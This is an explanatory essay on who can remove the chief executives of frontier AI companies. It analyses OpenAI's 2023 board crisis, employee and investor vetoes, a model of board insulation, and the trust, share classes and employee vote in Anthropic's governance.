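# Independent authority over the chief executives of frontier AI companies

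## Who can remove the head of an AI company, and what happened at OpenAI in 2023

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their chief executives have a large say in how the technology develops. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, an internal group assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

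In an ordinary company, directors elected by the shareholders can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Some AI companies have given part of this power to a nonprofit or a trust. Governments could also hold some of it, through special shares, licences, or orders that bar an executive from the industry. These alternatives all aim to give power over the company to an insulated body, meaning one whose members cannot easily be dismissed, paid or punished by staff or investors.

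In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days he had the job back. Much of the argument about who can remove the head of an AI company goes back to this case.

### How companies divide authority over a chief executive

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors. The directors, acting as a board, appoint the chief executive, approve the largest decisions, and can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. The chief executive runs the business day to day. A dismissed chief executive may be owed a large payment under their contract, but normally has no contractual right to stay in the post. Shareholders usually cannot reverse a dismissal themselves. They have to replace the directors and rely on the new board to reverse it.

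Shareholders' voting power need not match how much of the company they own. Many American technology companies, including Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, issue two classes of voting shares. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, while those of founders and insiders typically carry 10 or even 20 (Fortune, 2026). Companies say this lets founders think about the long term, while critics say it makes founders less accountable. A founder with enough of these shares picks the directors, even when the founder is also the chief executive they are supposed to supervise.

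A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. Its stated purpose, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors' duty to balance these interests gives them some legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit, but it does not give the public a vote or, by itself, change who can dismiss the chief executive.

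All of this concerns formal authority, the legal right to make a decision. Economists who study organisations distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. People without the legal right have real authority when they can make a decision too damaging to keep. Employees have a staff veto if they can force the reversal of a decision by threatening to leave together. Funders and suppliers have an investor veto if they can do so by voting, suing, or withholding money or computing capacity.

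AI companies are unusually vulnerable to pressure from employees and investors. Much of their value lies in the skills of people rivals would gladly hire, and they need a lot of outside money and chips to train the next model. A board can therefore have an unquestioned right to dismiss the chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last if employees or investors oppose it.

### Five days in November 2023

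OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured so that it could raise capital, but the nonprofit's board still governed everything OpenAI did. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so investors in the business had no vote on who joined the board, and the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. On paper, this made the board more independent of investors than most company boards.

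OpenAI's board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University.

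On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had removed Altman as chief executive and director, and that Brockman would step down as chairman. The directors' only charge, in the announcement from OpenAI (2023), was that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered them in doing their job. They said they had reached this conclusion after a "deliberative review process", but gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and expected a "seamless transition". They also expected Brockman to stay on and report to her, but he resigned within hours, Fortune (2023) reported.

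Weekend talks about bringing Altman back failed, and on Sunday night Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then hired Altman and Brockman, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. By Monday, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, was interim chief executive, according to PYMNTS. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in four days.

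Microsoft's move made it much easier for the staff to leave. On Monday 20 November they sent the board a letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, the signatories might follow the two men to Microsoft. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quotes the letter as calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The signatories added that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees at its new subsidiary. If the assurance was good, these employees risked rather little income by threatening to resign, unlike most people who do so.

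Press reports give different numbers of signatures, mostly because the list grew during the day. Around 500 people signed at the outset and more than 700 had by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. Maginative put the figure at over 737. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the latest and most exact count, 747 of 770 employees (97%) by the end of Monday. An early figure of 505 out of 700 still appears in some accounts, but it is too low for both the number of signatures and the size of the workforce.

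Sutskever was among the signatories, three days after voting for the dismissal. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote that Monday. In 2026 he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He also confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". His testimony is the most direct evidence of how the staff veto worked, because by his account he changed sides over the threat to OpenAI, without withdrawing his complaint about Altman.

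That left three directors holding out. They were a majority of the four who remained, and neither staff nor investors could vote them out, so the signatories could only ask them to resign. Investors were still working to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not oppose his return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The directors could no longer get the outcome they had voted for, which was OpenAI with its staff and without Altman. Altman would either return to run OpenAI or go to Microsoft with most of OpenAI's staff, and Microsoft could accept either result.

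Altman returned four days after his dismissal according to Stokel-Walker, or five according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reports that Toner and McCauley lost their seats when he returned.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In the first days, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public, an account that Fortune (2023) repeated. According to Stokel-Walker's summary, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. Toner's testimony in 2026 mostly agrees with the review. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour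 involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight.

If the review is right, the episode is weaker evidence than people sometimes suggest, because the directors were not trying to stop the release of a dangerous model. Nobody knows whether 747 people would have signed a letter defending such a release. But trust and safety are hard to separate here, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them are in a poor position to judge whether a model is safe.

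It is also unclear from these five days how much of the reversal was due to the staff and how much to the investors. The staff's letter depended on Microsoft's assurance of jobs, and the investors' case for Altman depended on the prospect that almost all the staff would leave. Each group strengthened the other's position, so a body that could withstand pressure from only one of them might well have given way too.

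The board may also have been wrong to remove Altman. He was a popular co-founder, and the board gave only a sentence or two of explanation, so employees had little reason to take its side. People who worked with Altman may have known him better than three outside directors did. If so, the staff veto corrected a mistake that a better-insulated board would have made permanent. The trial testimony is some evidence against this view, since two of the harshest witnesses, Murati and Sutskever, were senior insiders who questioned Altman's truthfulness. Murati said that he had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. But neither of them persuaded the other employees in 2023, and the directors did not publish what they had heard.

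### Who can dismiss the chief executive in December 2026

OpenAI has since changed its structure, and two of its competitors, SpaceX and Anthropic, have sold shares to the public. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, listed in June. It had acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, effective 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its offering, priced at $83 a share. A later version of SpaceX's prospectus, *S-1/A#2*, sets out the terms on which anyone could remove Musk.

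Mark Zuckerberg, a founder of Meta, has also held a majority of its votes since it went public in 2012. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together long held a little over half of its votes.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses the directors | Can founders' votes block a dismissal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the commercial company | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes all of them (Stokel-Walker) | No |
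| Anthropic | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' 50.1% of general votes decides the rest (Anthropic) | Not if the trust's directors agree on it |
| Alphabet | The board | Shareholders, with extra votes for founders | Yes, if Page and Brin act together to replace the board |
| Meta | The board | Shareholders, with extra votes for the founder | Yes: Zuckerberg, who is also chief executive, can replace the board |
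| SpaceX, including xAI | Nobody, without a majority of the Class B votes | Class B holders elect 51%; all voting shareholders elect the rest (SpaceX) | Yes: Musk, who is also chief executive, holds most of Class B |

Under the ordinary rules, Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his votes to install directors who would reappoint him, so no sensible board would dismiss him without his consent. Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, hold the same kind of shares, but neither is chief executive any longer. If they agree, they can elect a board that will force out a chief executive or keep one whom the other shareholders want gone.

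SpaceX has gone much further than either. Its charter requires the approval of a Class B majority before anyone can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. The board therefore cannot dismiss him on its own, as OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman. Musk owns more than 90% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Together with his ordinary shares and those he could acquire through options, they give him about 84.4% of all shareholder votes. Before the listing, overseers of investment funds protested in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could lose his position only by voting against himself, Fortune (2026) reported.

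SpaceX's Class B holders can remove the directors they elect at any time, with or without cause, and can do so by written consent, without a meeting or notice. Musk can therefore remove a majority of the company's directors whenever he chooses. Class B shares stay with a small number of holders because the company may issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain entities that the charter permits, and any Class B share sold to an outsider becomes an ordinary share with one vote.

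Investors are also less able to block decisions by suing at SpaceX than at most companies. The bylaws send shareholders' disputes with the company or its managers to the Texas Business Court, or to private arbitration if that court declines the case. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, a shareholder must hold at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the total, keep them for six months, and solicit the holders of 67% of the voting power. Staff could still resign together, and customers and lenders could still stop doing business with the company, but no group outside Musk's circle has a formal power that such pressure could support.

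At three of the five companies, the chief executive also runs large businesses outside AI. Forcing Musk out over Grok's conduct would also remove the head of a launch business and a satellite network with government customers. Dismissing the chief executive of Meta or Alphabet would remove the head of one of the world's largest advertising businesses. This makes a dismissal over AI more disruptive, whoever has the right to order it.

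OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier AI companies where a body that investors do not choose controls a majority of the board. Anthropic's founders cannot vote on the directors whom the trust elects, so their votes alone cannot save a chief executive whom those directors want to remove. OpenAI's foundation can replace the whole board of the business. Despite three years of restructuring, this still resembles the position on 17 November 2023, when a nonprofit also controlled the business and its directors had all the legal power they needed to remove the chief executive.

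OpenAI's directors in 2023 were already close to being a body that staff and investors could not punish. Three of the four who voted Altman out had no equity in the company, and investors could not vote them off the board. The pressure reached them through OpenAI itself, which they had a duty to protect and which was about to lose nearly all its staff. A trust or regulator at a greater distance might have accepted that loss, or might have made the employees' threat to leave for Microsoft pointless by binding Microsoft as well. But it would also have been further from the people who worked with Altman and had complaints about him, and it would have had to explain to 747 employees and the investors why it had the right to decide.

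## What insulation protects a decision from, and what it does not

OpenAI's directors were well protected in 2023, but their decision to remove the chief executive lasted only five days. Calling such a board "independent" is too vague, because a board can be free of one source of pressure and still be unable to resist another. Directors can be pressured through the threat of dismissal, their financial interests, lawsuits, or the company's dependence on its staff and capital.

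### Four kinds of insulation

A body is insulated from dismissal if nobody outside it can remove its members. OpenAI's directors had this protection. A majority of them could add or remove members, and *Non-profit motives*, a November 2023 article in The Economist, described the board as answerable only to itself.

The directors were also largely free of financial interest. When OpenAI (2019) set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit, it allowed only a minority of directors to hold a stake in that company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The law firm Foley & Lardner saw no sign in the available reports that any director stood to gain personally from removing Altman.

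Lawsuits were a smaller threat to OpenAI's board than to an ordinary company's. Usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit's board. Investors and employees had also signed agreements that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. But Foley & Lardner doubted that the law let the directors consider only humanity's interests and ignore those of investors and employees.

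Anthropic's trust has a different legal form, with no named beneficiaries who could take the trustees to court. Its lawyers say the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) points out that shareholders have a reason to sue trustees who cost the company money, and little reason to sue trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable strategy.

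None of these protections reduced OpenAI's need for people, money and computers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. A trust or foundation can protect its members from dismissal, financial temptation and, to some extent, lawsuits, but it cannot make the company less dependent on its staff, investors and computing providers.

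Today's arrangements lack some of the protection from dismissal that OpenAI's directors had in 2023. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can now remove up to a third of the directors of OpenAI's commercial company in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The legal scholars Fried and Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a large majority of Anthropic's stockholders can end the trust.

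### Why staff and suppliers may pull a company towards profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments over time. Suppose a company avoids polluting, and a bidder offers to buy it, planning to raise its profits by polluting. Many shareholders may dislike the plan, but each has so few votes that selling seems to make no difference, so they sell. Directors who want to keep control foresee this and have the company pollute before a bidder appears. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without any bidder.

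*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that their founders guarded against the wrong people. The danger came from "superstakeholders", the indispensable employees and suppliers who also hold equity. Small shareholders were not the threat, because the companies were private and did not have many of them. An ordinary investor who dislikes a decision can sell or complain, but a supplier of computing capacity, or most of the research staff, can stop the company's work.

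Equity also changes what employees want. Those who receive only a salary have reason to prefer a cautious employer, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails but earn nothing extra if it succeeds. Shares give them part of the gains, and skilled AI developers have little fear of unemployment. Start-ups pay in shares because they lack the cash to pay scarce people and suppliers in full, so OpenAI could hardly have avoided creating this pressure to take risks.

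Altman's dismissal in November 2023 derailed a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees turn shares into cash, according to Foley & Lardner. Some outside investors considered valuing their stakes at zero. The Harvard Law Review article describes its account of the staff's motives as speculative, and money is only one possible explanation. Employees who admired Altman or wanted OpenAI to survive would have signed the same letter.

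Investors' influence on OpenAI's later restructuring is easier to document. SoftBank made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on such a change, according to *The OpenAI governance transition*. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let the restructuring proceed, so a commentary in Fortune (2026) goes somewhat too far in concluding that each of OpenAI's legal forms failed because of the capital the company needed.

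The staff veto can work against executives as well as for them. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) describes a dispute in which OpenAI employees prevailed over one of the company's leaders.

Anthropic has listed on the stock market since the Harvard Law Review article appeared, so it now has the small, scattered shareholders of Hart and Zingales's original theory as well as staff and suppliers who hold equity. Its founders' votes make a hostile takeover unlikely, but investors' reaction to a dismissal would show in the share price within minutes.

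### When a dismissal holds

A simple model shows how much insulation can achieve while the company still depends on others. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Let M be the gain to the mission from a new leader, and D the damage to the mission if staff and capital leave. Let p be the chance that they leave, and k the personal harm to the deciders from standing firm, such as losing a seat, losing money or being sued.

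An exposed board, which bears the personal cost, holds firm if

M > pD + k.

An insulated board holds firm if

M > pD.

If M = 30, D = 100 and k = 20, the exposed board holds firm when 30 is greater than 100p + 20, so p must be below 0.1. The insulated board holds firm when 30 is greater than 100p, so p must be below 0.3. Insulation therefore changes the outcome only if the chance of a mass departure is between 10% and 30%.

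The chance of a mass departure was almost certainly higher in November 2023. Not all of the 747 signatories would have left, but Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the directors could hardly have put the chance below 30%. If p is 0.95, an insulated board would need a gain to the mission of more than 95 to hold firm, and an exposed board would need more than 115.

The limit on p is (M − k)/D for the exposed board and M/D for the insulated one. In the table, M is 30, k is 20, and the damage, D, varies.

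| Damage if staff and capital leave (D) | Exposed board holds firm if p is below | Insulated board holds firm if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.40 | Any value: it holds firm even if departure is certain |

Insulation raises the limit by 40 percentage points when the damage is 50, but by only 10 when it is 200. If the damage is less than the gain to the mission, an insulated board can let everyone leave. Insulation therefore helps least at the companies that depend most on their staff and capital, and frontier AI companies are among the most dependent.

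The size of the damage depends on what the mission requires. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leadership that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Someone could reasonably agree and still dread the prospect of the same people continuing the same work at Microsoft with no nonprofit overseeing them.

The model leaves out that threats depend on how people expect the board to respond. Employees have less reason to threaten to leave if they think the directors will not give in. A board with a reputation for holding firm might face a lower p from the start, in which case the model understates the value of insulation.

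### How to lower the chance of departure and the damage

A successor whom the staff know and accept would lower both. OpenAI's board named Murati interim chief executive, but she soon began working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her. In 2026 Murati said at a Bloomberg event that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技, 2026). She was defending her own decision, but she was also well placed to judge the danger. Toner thinks Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realising that her own choice would decide it. A board that wants its choice to last needs the successor's firm agreement before it announces anything.

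Even an orderly succession may not prevent a board from reversing its decision. The chipmaker Nvidia lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November 2026, after he admitted an affair that raised national security questions. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, took over at once. The board refused Huang's offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November, and the shares opened 33% higher. Staff and investors had petitioned for his return, but President Trump had also called for it and took credit for it (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

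In its statement, Nvidia gave other reasons. The directors had satisfied themselves about Huang's candour, and senior officials had given them input on national security. They may simply have changed their minds. But Trump said that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do", and a governance expert told CBS News (2026) that the reversal showed a "lack of courage". Nvidia has an ordinary board, so the case does not show how a trust or foundation would hold up. It shows that protection from staff and investors may be of little use if a government wants the chief executive back.

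If the board had published its reasons for firing Altman, it might have persuaded some of OpenAI's staff to stay. According to Foley & Lardner, the board had no clear plan for explaining itself, and Altman and his allies gave their own account on social media. In 2026 Murati testified that Altman had once told her, falsely, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Employees who had heard such an allegation from the board in November 2023 might have been slower to sign the letter threatening to quit. Publishing it would have carried risks, including a lawsuit from Altman and the exposure of colleagues who had complained in confidence.

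Staff would also have less reason to leave if their wealth did not depend on one person. A company could pay more in cash, or arrange share sales that buyers must complete even if the chief executive changes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals over about three years. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it gains power over everyone's pay. Some harms may also appear only decades after the shares have paid out.

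The article also discusses special bonds that would let a company pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of equity. With one type, the company does not have to repay the debt if it meets its social goals. Another type converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes the other owners and so gives them a reason to resist abandoning it. But few investors want to lend on such terms, and an AI company needs very large sums.

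Computing contracts would reduce the damage if they obliged the supplier to keep delivering after a change of leader. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did, because a 2025 change to their agreement let it build its own capacity and it has since made large deals with other companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). It has also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But these contracts also commit OpenAI to pay. Altman put its total financial obligation at $1.4 trillion over the next few years, and the need to keep raising such sums makes OpenAI more dependent on investors.

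### Why a regulator's power reaches further than a trust's

A company's trust or foundation gets its power from the company's charter and shares. It can replace directors, and through them the chief executive, but it has no authority over other companies. OpenAI's board could not forbid Microsoft from hiring Altman and his colleagues. A dismissed founder can take staff to a rival or start a new company that no trust oversees.

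A regulator's power comes from laws that can cover every company doing the same work in its territory. If training or releasing a powerful model requires a licence, staff who move from OpenAI to Microsoft face the same conditions. This lowers D, because their work stays under the same limits, and p, because nobody can escape those limits by moving.

But the rule has to match the problem. In 2023 the board's complaint was about Altman's candour, and rules about models would have left Microsoft free to employ him. Only an order against him personally could have kept him from running the new group. Some staff might still have resigned out of loyalty, and no national regulator could have stopped them from working in a country with looser rules.

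*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that citizens who believe the risks of AI are serious should not leave the matter to private arrangements, because employees who doubt the warnings can choose companies with better pay and fewer rules, and investors who doubt them can fund those companies. Soon after Altman's return, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita similarly argued that a company with a serious social purpose must constrain both investors and executives, and that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive (Board Agenda, *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023).

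### The case for keeping the staff and investor vetoes

A board that nobody can remove may be careless, badly informed or wrong. In that case, the power of staff and investors to reverse its decisions may be the only check on it.

Foley & Lardner's criticisms of OpenAI's board support this view. The directors surprised nearly everyone, told Microsoft only minutes before the public, and apparently gave little thought to the share sale. None had deep experience of corporate governance, and no one on the board represented investors. Even one investor representative could have warned the directors how Microsoft and the staff would respond.

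Most critics worry that mission guardians, people who may override investors for the sake of a company's purpose, will be too timid. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and lose nothing if they are wrong. In Fried and Reiter's account, OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes and may also have made the company less safe, since several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. The claim about safety is hard to prove, because those researchers might have left anyway.

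In the model, too, an insulated board acts on its own estimate of M, which may be wrong. Insulation therefore saves bad dismissals over the same range in which it saves good ones. Suppose the board believes that a new leader would bring a gain of 30, when the change would really do harm. If the chance of departure is 20%, an insulated board goes ahead because its cost is only 20, while an exposed board gives way because its total cost is 40.

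The 747 employee signatures demanding Altman's return are weak evidence that OpenAI's board was wrong, even though employees may judge a chief executive better than directors do. Employees risked little by signing because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Murati had concerns about Altman's leadership but, like Sutskever, supported his return to save OpenAI.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) suggests that the employees' success could also embolden employees elsewhere to defy unpopular boards, and calls this a kind of informal unionisation. That would be welcome where a board is reckless, though much less so where it is holding back a profitable but dangerous model.

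A company could keep these checks but make them more orderly. Anthropic's termination vote is an investor veto that requires a large majority, and Fried and Reiter expect it to deter the trustees from rash decisions. It may also deter them from brave ones, since it restores some of the personal risk that insulation was meant to remove. Staff could also vote formally, after the board has published its reasons and while any rival's job offer is still open.

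## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and its employees' votes

Anthropic already has a formal staff vote, but it covers one board seat, not the chief executive. It is part of a structure that took effect when the company listed in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors, and seven of the founders control the election of the other three. If the trust and a board committee disagree about one particular trust-elected director, the employees may decide.

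Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, uses the final prospectus to describe how seats are divided. Several more detailed rules come from accounts of the first version, which Anthropic filed on 26 October. The company may have changed those rules before its shares began trading on 19 November.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share, which largely separate voting rights from financial interests. The "general vote" in the table covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

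| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
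| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

Issuing new shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

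The seven founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic left out Ben Mann but told Dina that it was "still fair" to call him a cofounder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Giving shares away does not reduce their votes, and according to Lichtenberg a founder could give away 98% and keep the same voting power. Over time, the founders will have less money at stake when they vote. That weakens their incentive to favour profit, but it also means they will lose less money if they decide badly.

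The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of the Class A holders. If 60% of the Class A votes go to a board candidate, for example, so do 60% of the Class F votes, and the candidate wins with 60% of the total. A deadlock among the founders would therefore let the other shareholders fill three board seats. If all seven founders vote, the Amodeis need two others to vote with them to prevent this.

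The Class F share lapses once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The founders may also choose to give up control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. When the share ends, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms slow a hostile buyer, who would need more than one annual meeting to replace most of a board. The trust's share has no expiry date.

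Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, Zinner reports from the prospectus, but as holders of Class N shares neither has a say in the general vote. Seven companies bought Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. The investors with the most practical power over Anthropic therefore have almost no formal power as shareholders. However, when an unconnected buyer acquires Class N shares, they generally become Class A shares, which carry votes.

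### How the trust could bring about a dismissal

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the October filing expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They can give advice and choose directors.

The trustees would probably start by trying to persuade the directors they had already elected. In October these were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the first Trump White House. The fourth seat was empty. These directors owe their duties to the company and do not take orders from the trust, so they could listen to the trustees and still decide to keep Amodei.

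If the trust's directors agreed with the trustees, the board would have to vote to remove Amodei. Delaware law lets directors act without a meeting only if every director consents, so the trust's directors could not remove him just by signing a document. At a full meeting, four votes to three would be enough.

If the directors disagreed, the trustees could remove them and elect people who saw the matter differently. The trust can do this without anyone's approval for three of its four seats. The new directors would still have to consider the case and decide for themselves, and the trust would risk a lawsuit if it chose them because they had promised to vote a certain way.

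If Amodei were dismissed as chief executive, he would remain a director, since the trust does not control his seat, and the founders could keep re-electing him. He might also remain a member of the founders' company. Popular AI's account refers to the "continuing founders", which suggests that membership can end, but it does not give the conditions.

Those conditions could discourage the founders from resigning in protest. If membership depends on working at Anthropic, founders who resigned would give up their votes. Once five of the seven had been gone for 90 days, the Class F share would lapse and the ordinary shareholders would elect the three remaining directors. OpenAI's staff had no voting power to lose when they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, but Anthropic's founders might do better to stay and use their votes.

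### The employees' vote on one director

One of the trust's four directors is the "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct. These details come from 凤凰网's account of the October filing. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, also reports an additional approval requirement for one trust seat, so some version of the rule remained after the listing.

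The designated director's seat is far more important than the three seats the trust can fill as it likes, because three out of seven is one short of a majority. To dismiss the chief executive against the wishes of the founders' three directors, the trust also needs the designated director's vote.

Suppose the trust's other three directors want to remove Amodei and the designated director does not. The motion to remove him fails by three votes to four. The trust then tries to replace the designated director, the committee refuses, and the employees vote. If they back the director, Amodei stays. If they back the trust, it can appoint a new director and the board can vote again.

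If the designated director wants Amodei to go from the start, the trust has four votes without replacing anyone, and the employees never vote. The committee can object to a nomination or a removal, but nothing in the reported rule lets it remove a sitting director whom the trust wants to keep. The trust's best protection is therefore to fill the seat with someone of independent judgement when there is no dispute and the committee has little reason to refuse.

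The trust has few ways around the rule once a dispute has begun. It could allege cause to remove the director, but an honest disagreement about the chief executive is not normally misconduct, and the director could challenge the removal in court. Waiting for the director's term to end would not help much, because the successor would need the same approval, and under Delaware law a director normally stays in office until a successor takes office.

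Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on Anthropic's nominating committee, where she can help decide whether to contest the trust's choice of director. Nasdaq rules usually require independent directors to handle nominations, but they exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. Reuters reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust elects a majority of directors to keep the board independent of insiders, but that majority is also the legal basis for Daniela Amodei's seat on the committee.

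She cannot refuse a nominee by herself unless the committee's rules are very unusual. A board normally appoints its own committees, and four united trust directors could outvote the other three on who sits on this one. But a new trust majority might find the committee's members already in place when the dispute starts.

The employees' vote makes part of the staff veto official. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's can vote against the trust without doing so. That makes opposition easier, and employees may also be more honest about their views, especially if the ballot is secret. The founders receive no Class E shares, which keeps them out of the employees' vote. But 凤凰网 does not report whether employees vote by head or by number of shares, or how long they have to hear each side. If they vote by number of shares, senior staff with the most money at stake could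 dominate.

The formal vote does not replace the informal veto. Employees who lose the ballot, or who never get one because all four trust directors agree, can still sign a letter and threaten to leave. But unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, a trust that won the ballot would have evidence, before dismissing the chief executive, that a mass departure was less likely.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

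In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and that, with the employees, they can overrule the trust. They can overrule it in the most likely kind of dispute, but not in every case.

The table shows what would happen to a motion to dismiss Amodei if the three directors the trust does not elect all supported him.

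| Situation | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four trust directors want him to go | 4 | 3 | He goes, and the employees have no formal vote |
| The designated director supports him | 3 | 4 | He stays, and the employees can protect that director |
| The designated seat is empty because the committee and employees rejected a nominee | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| Another trust seat is empty | 3 | 3 | He stays until the trust fills the seat |
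| One trust seat is empty and Amodei takes no part | 3 | 2 | He goes, if enough directors attend |

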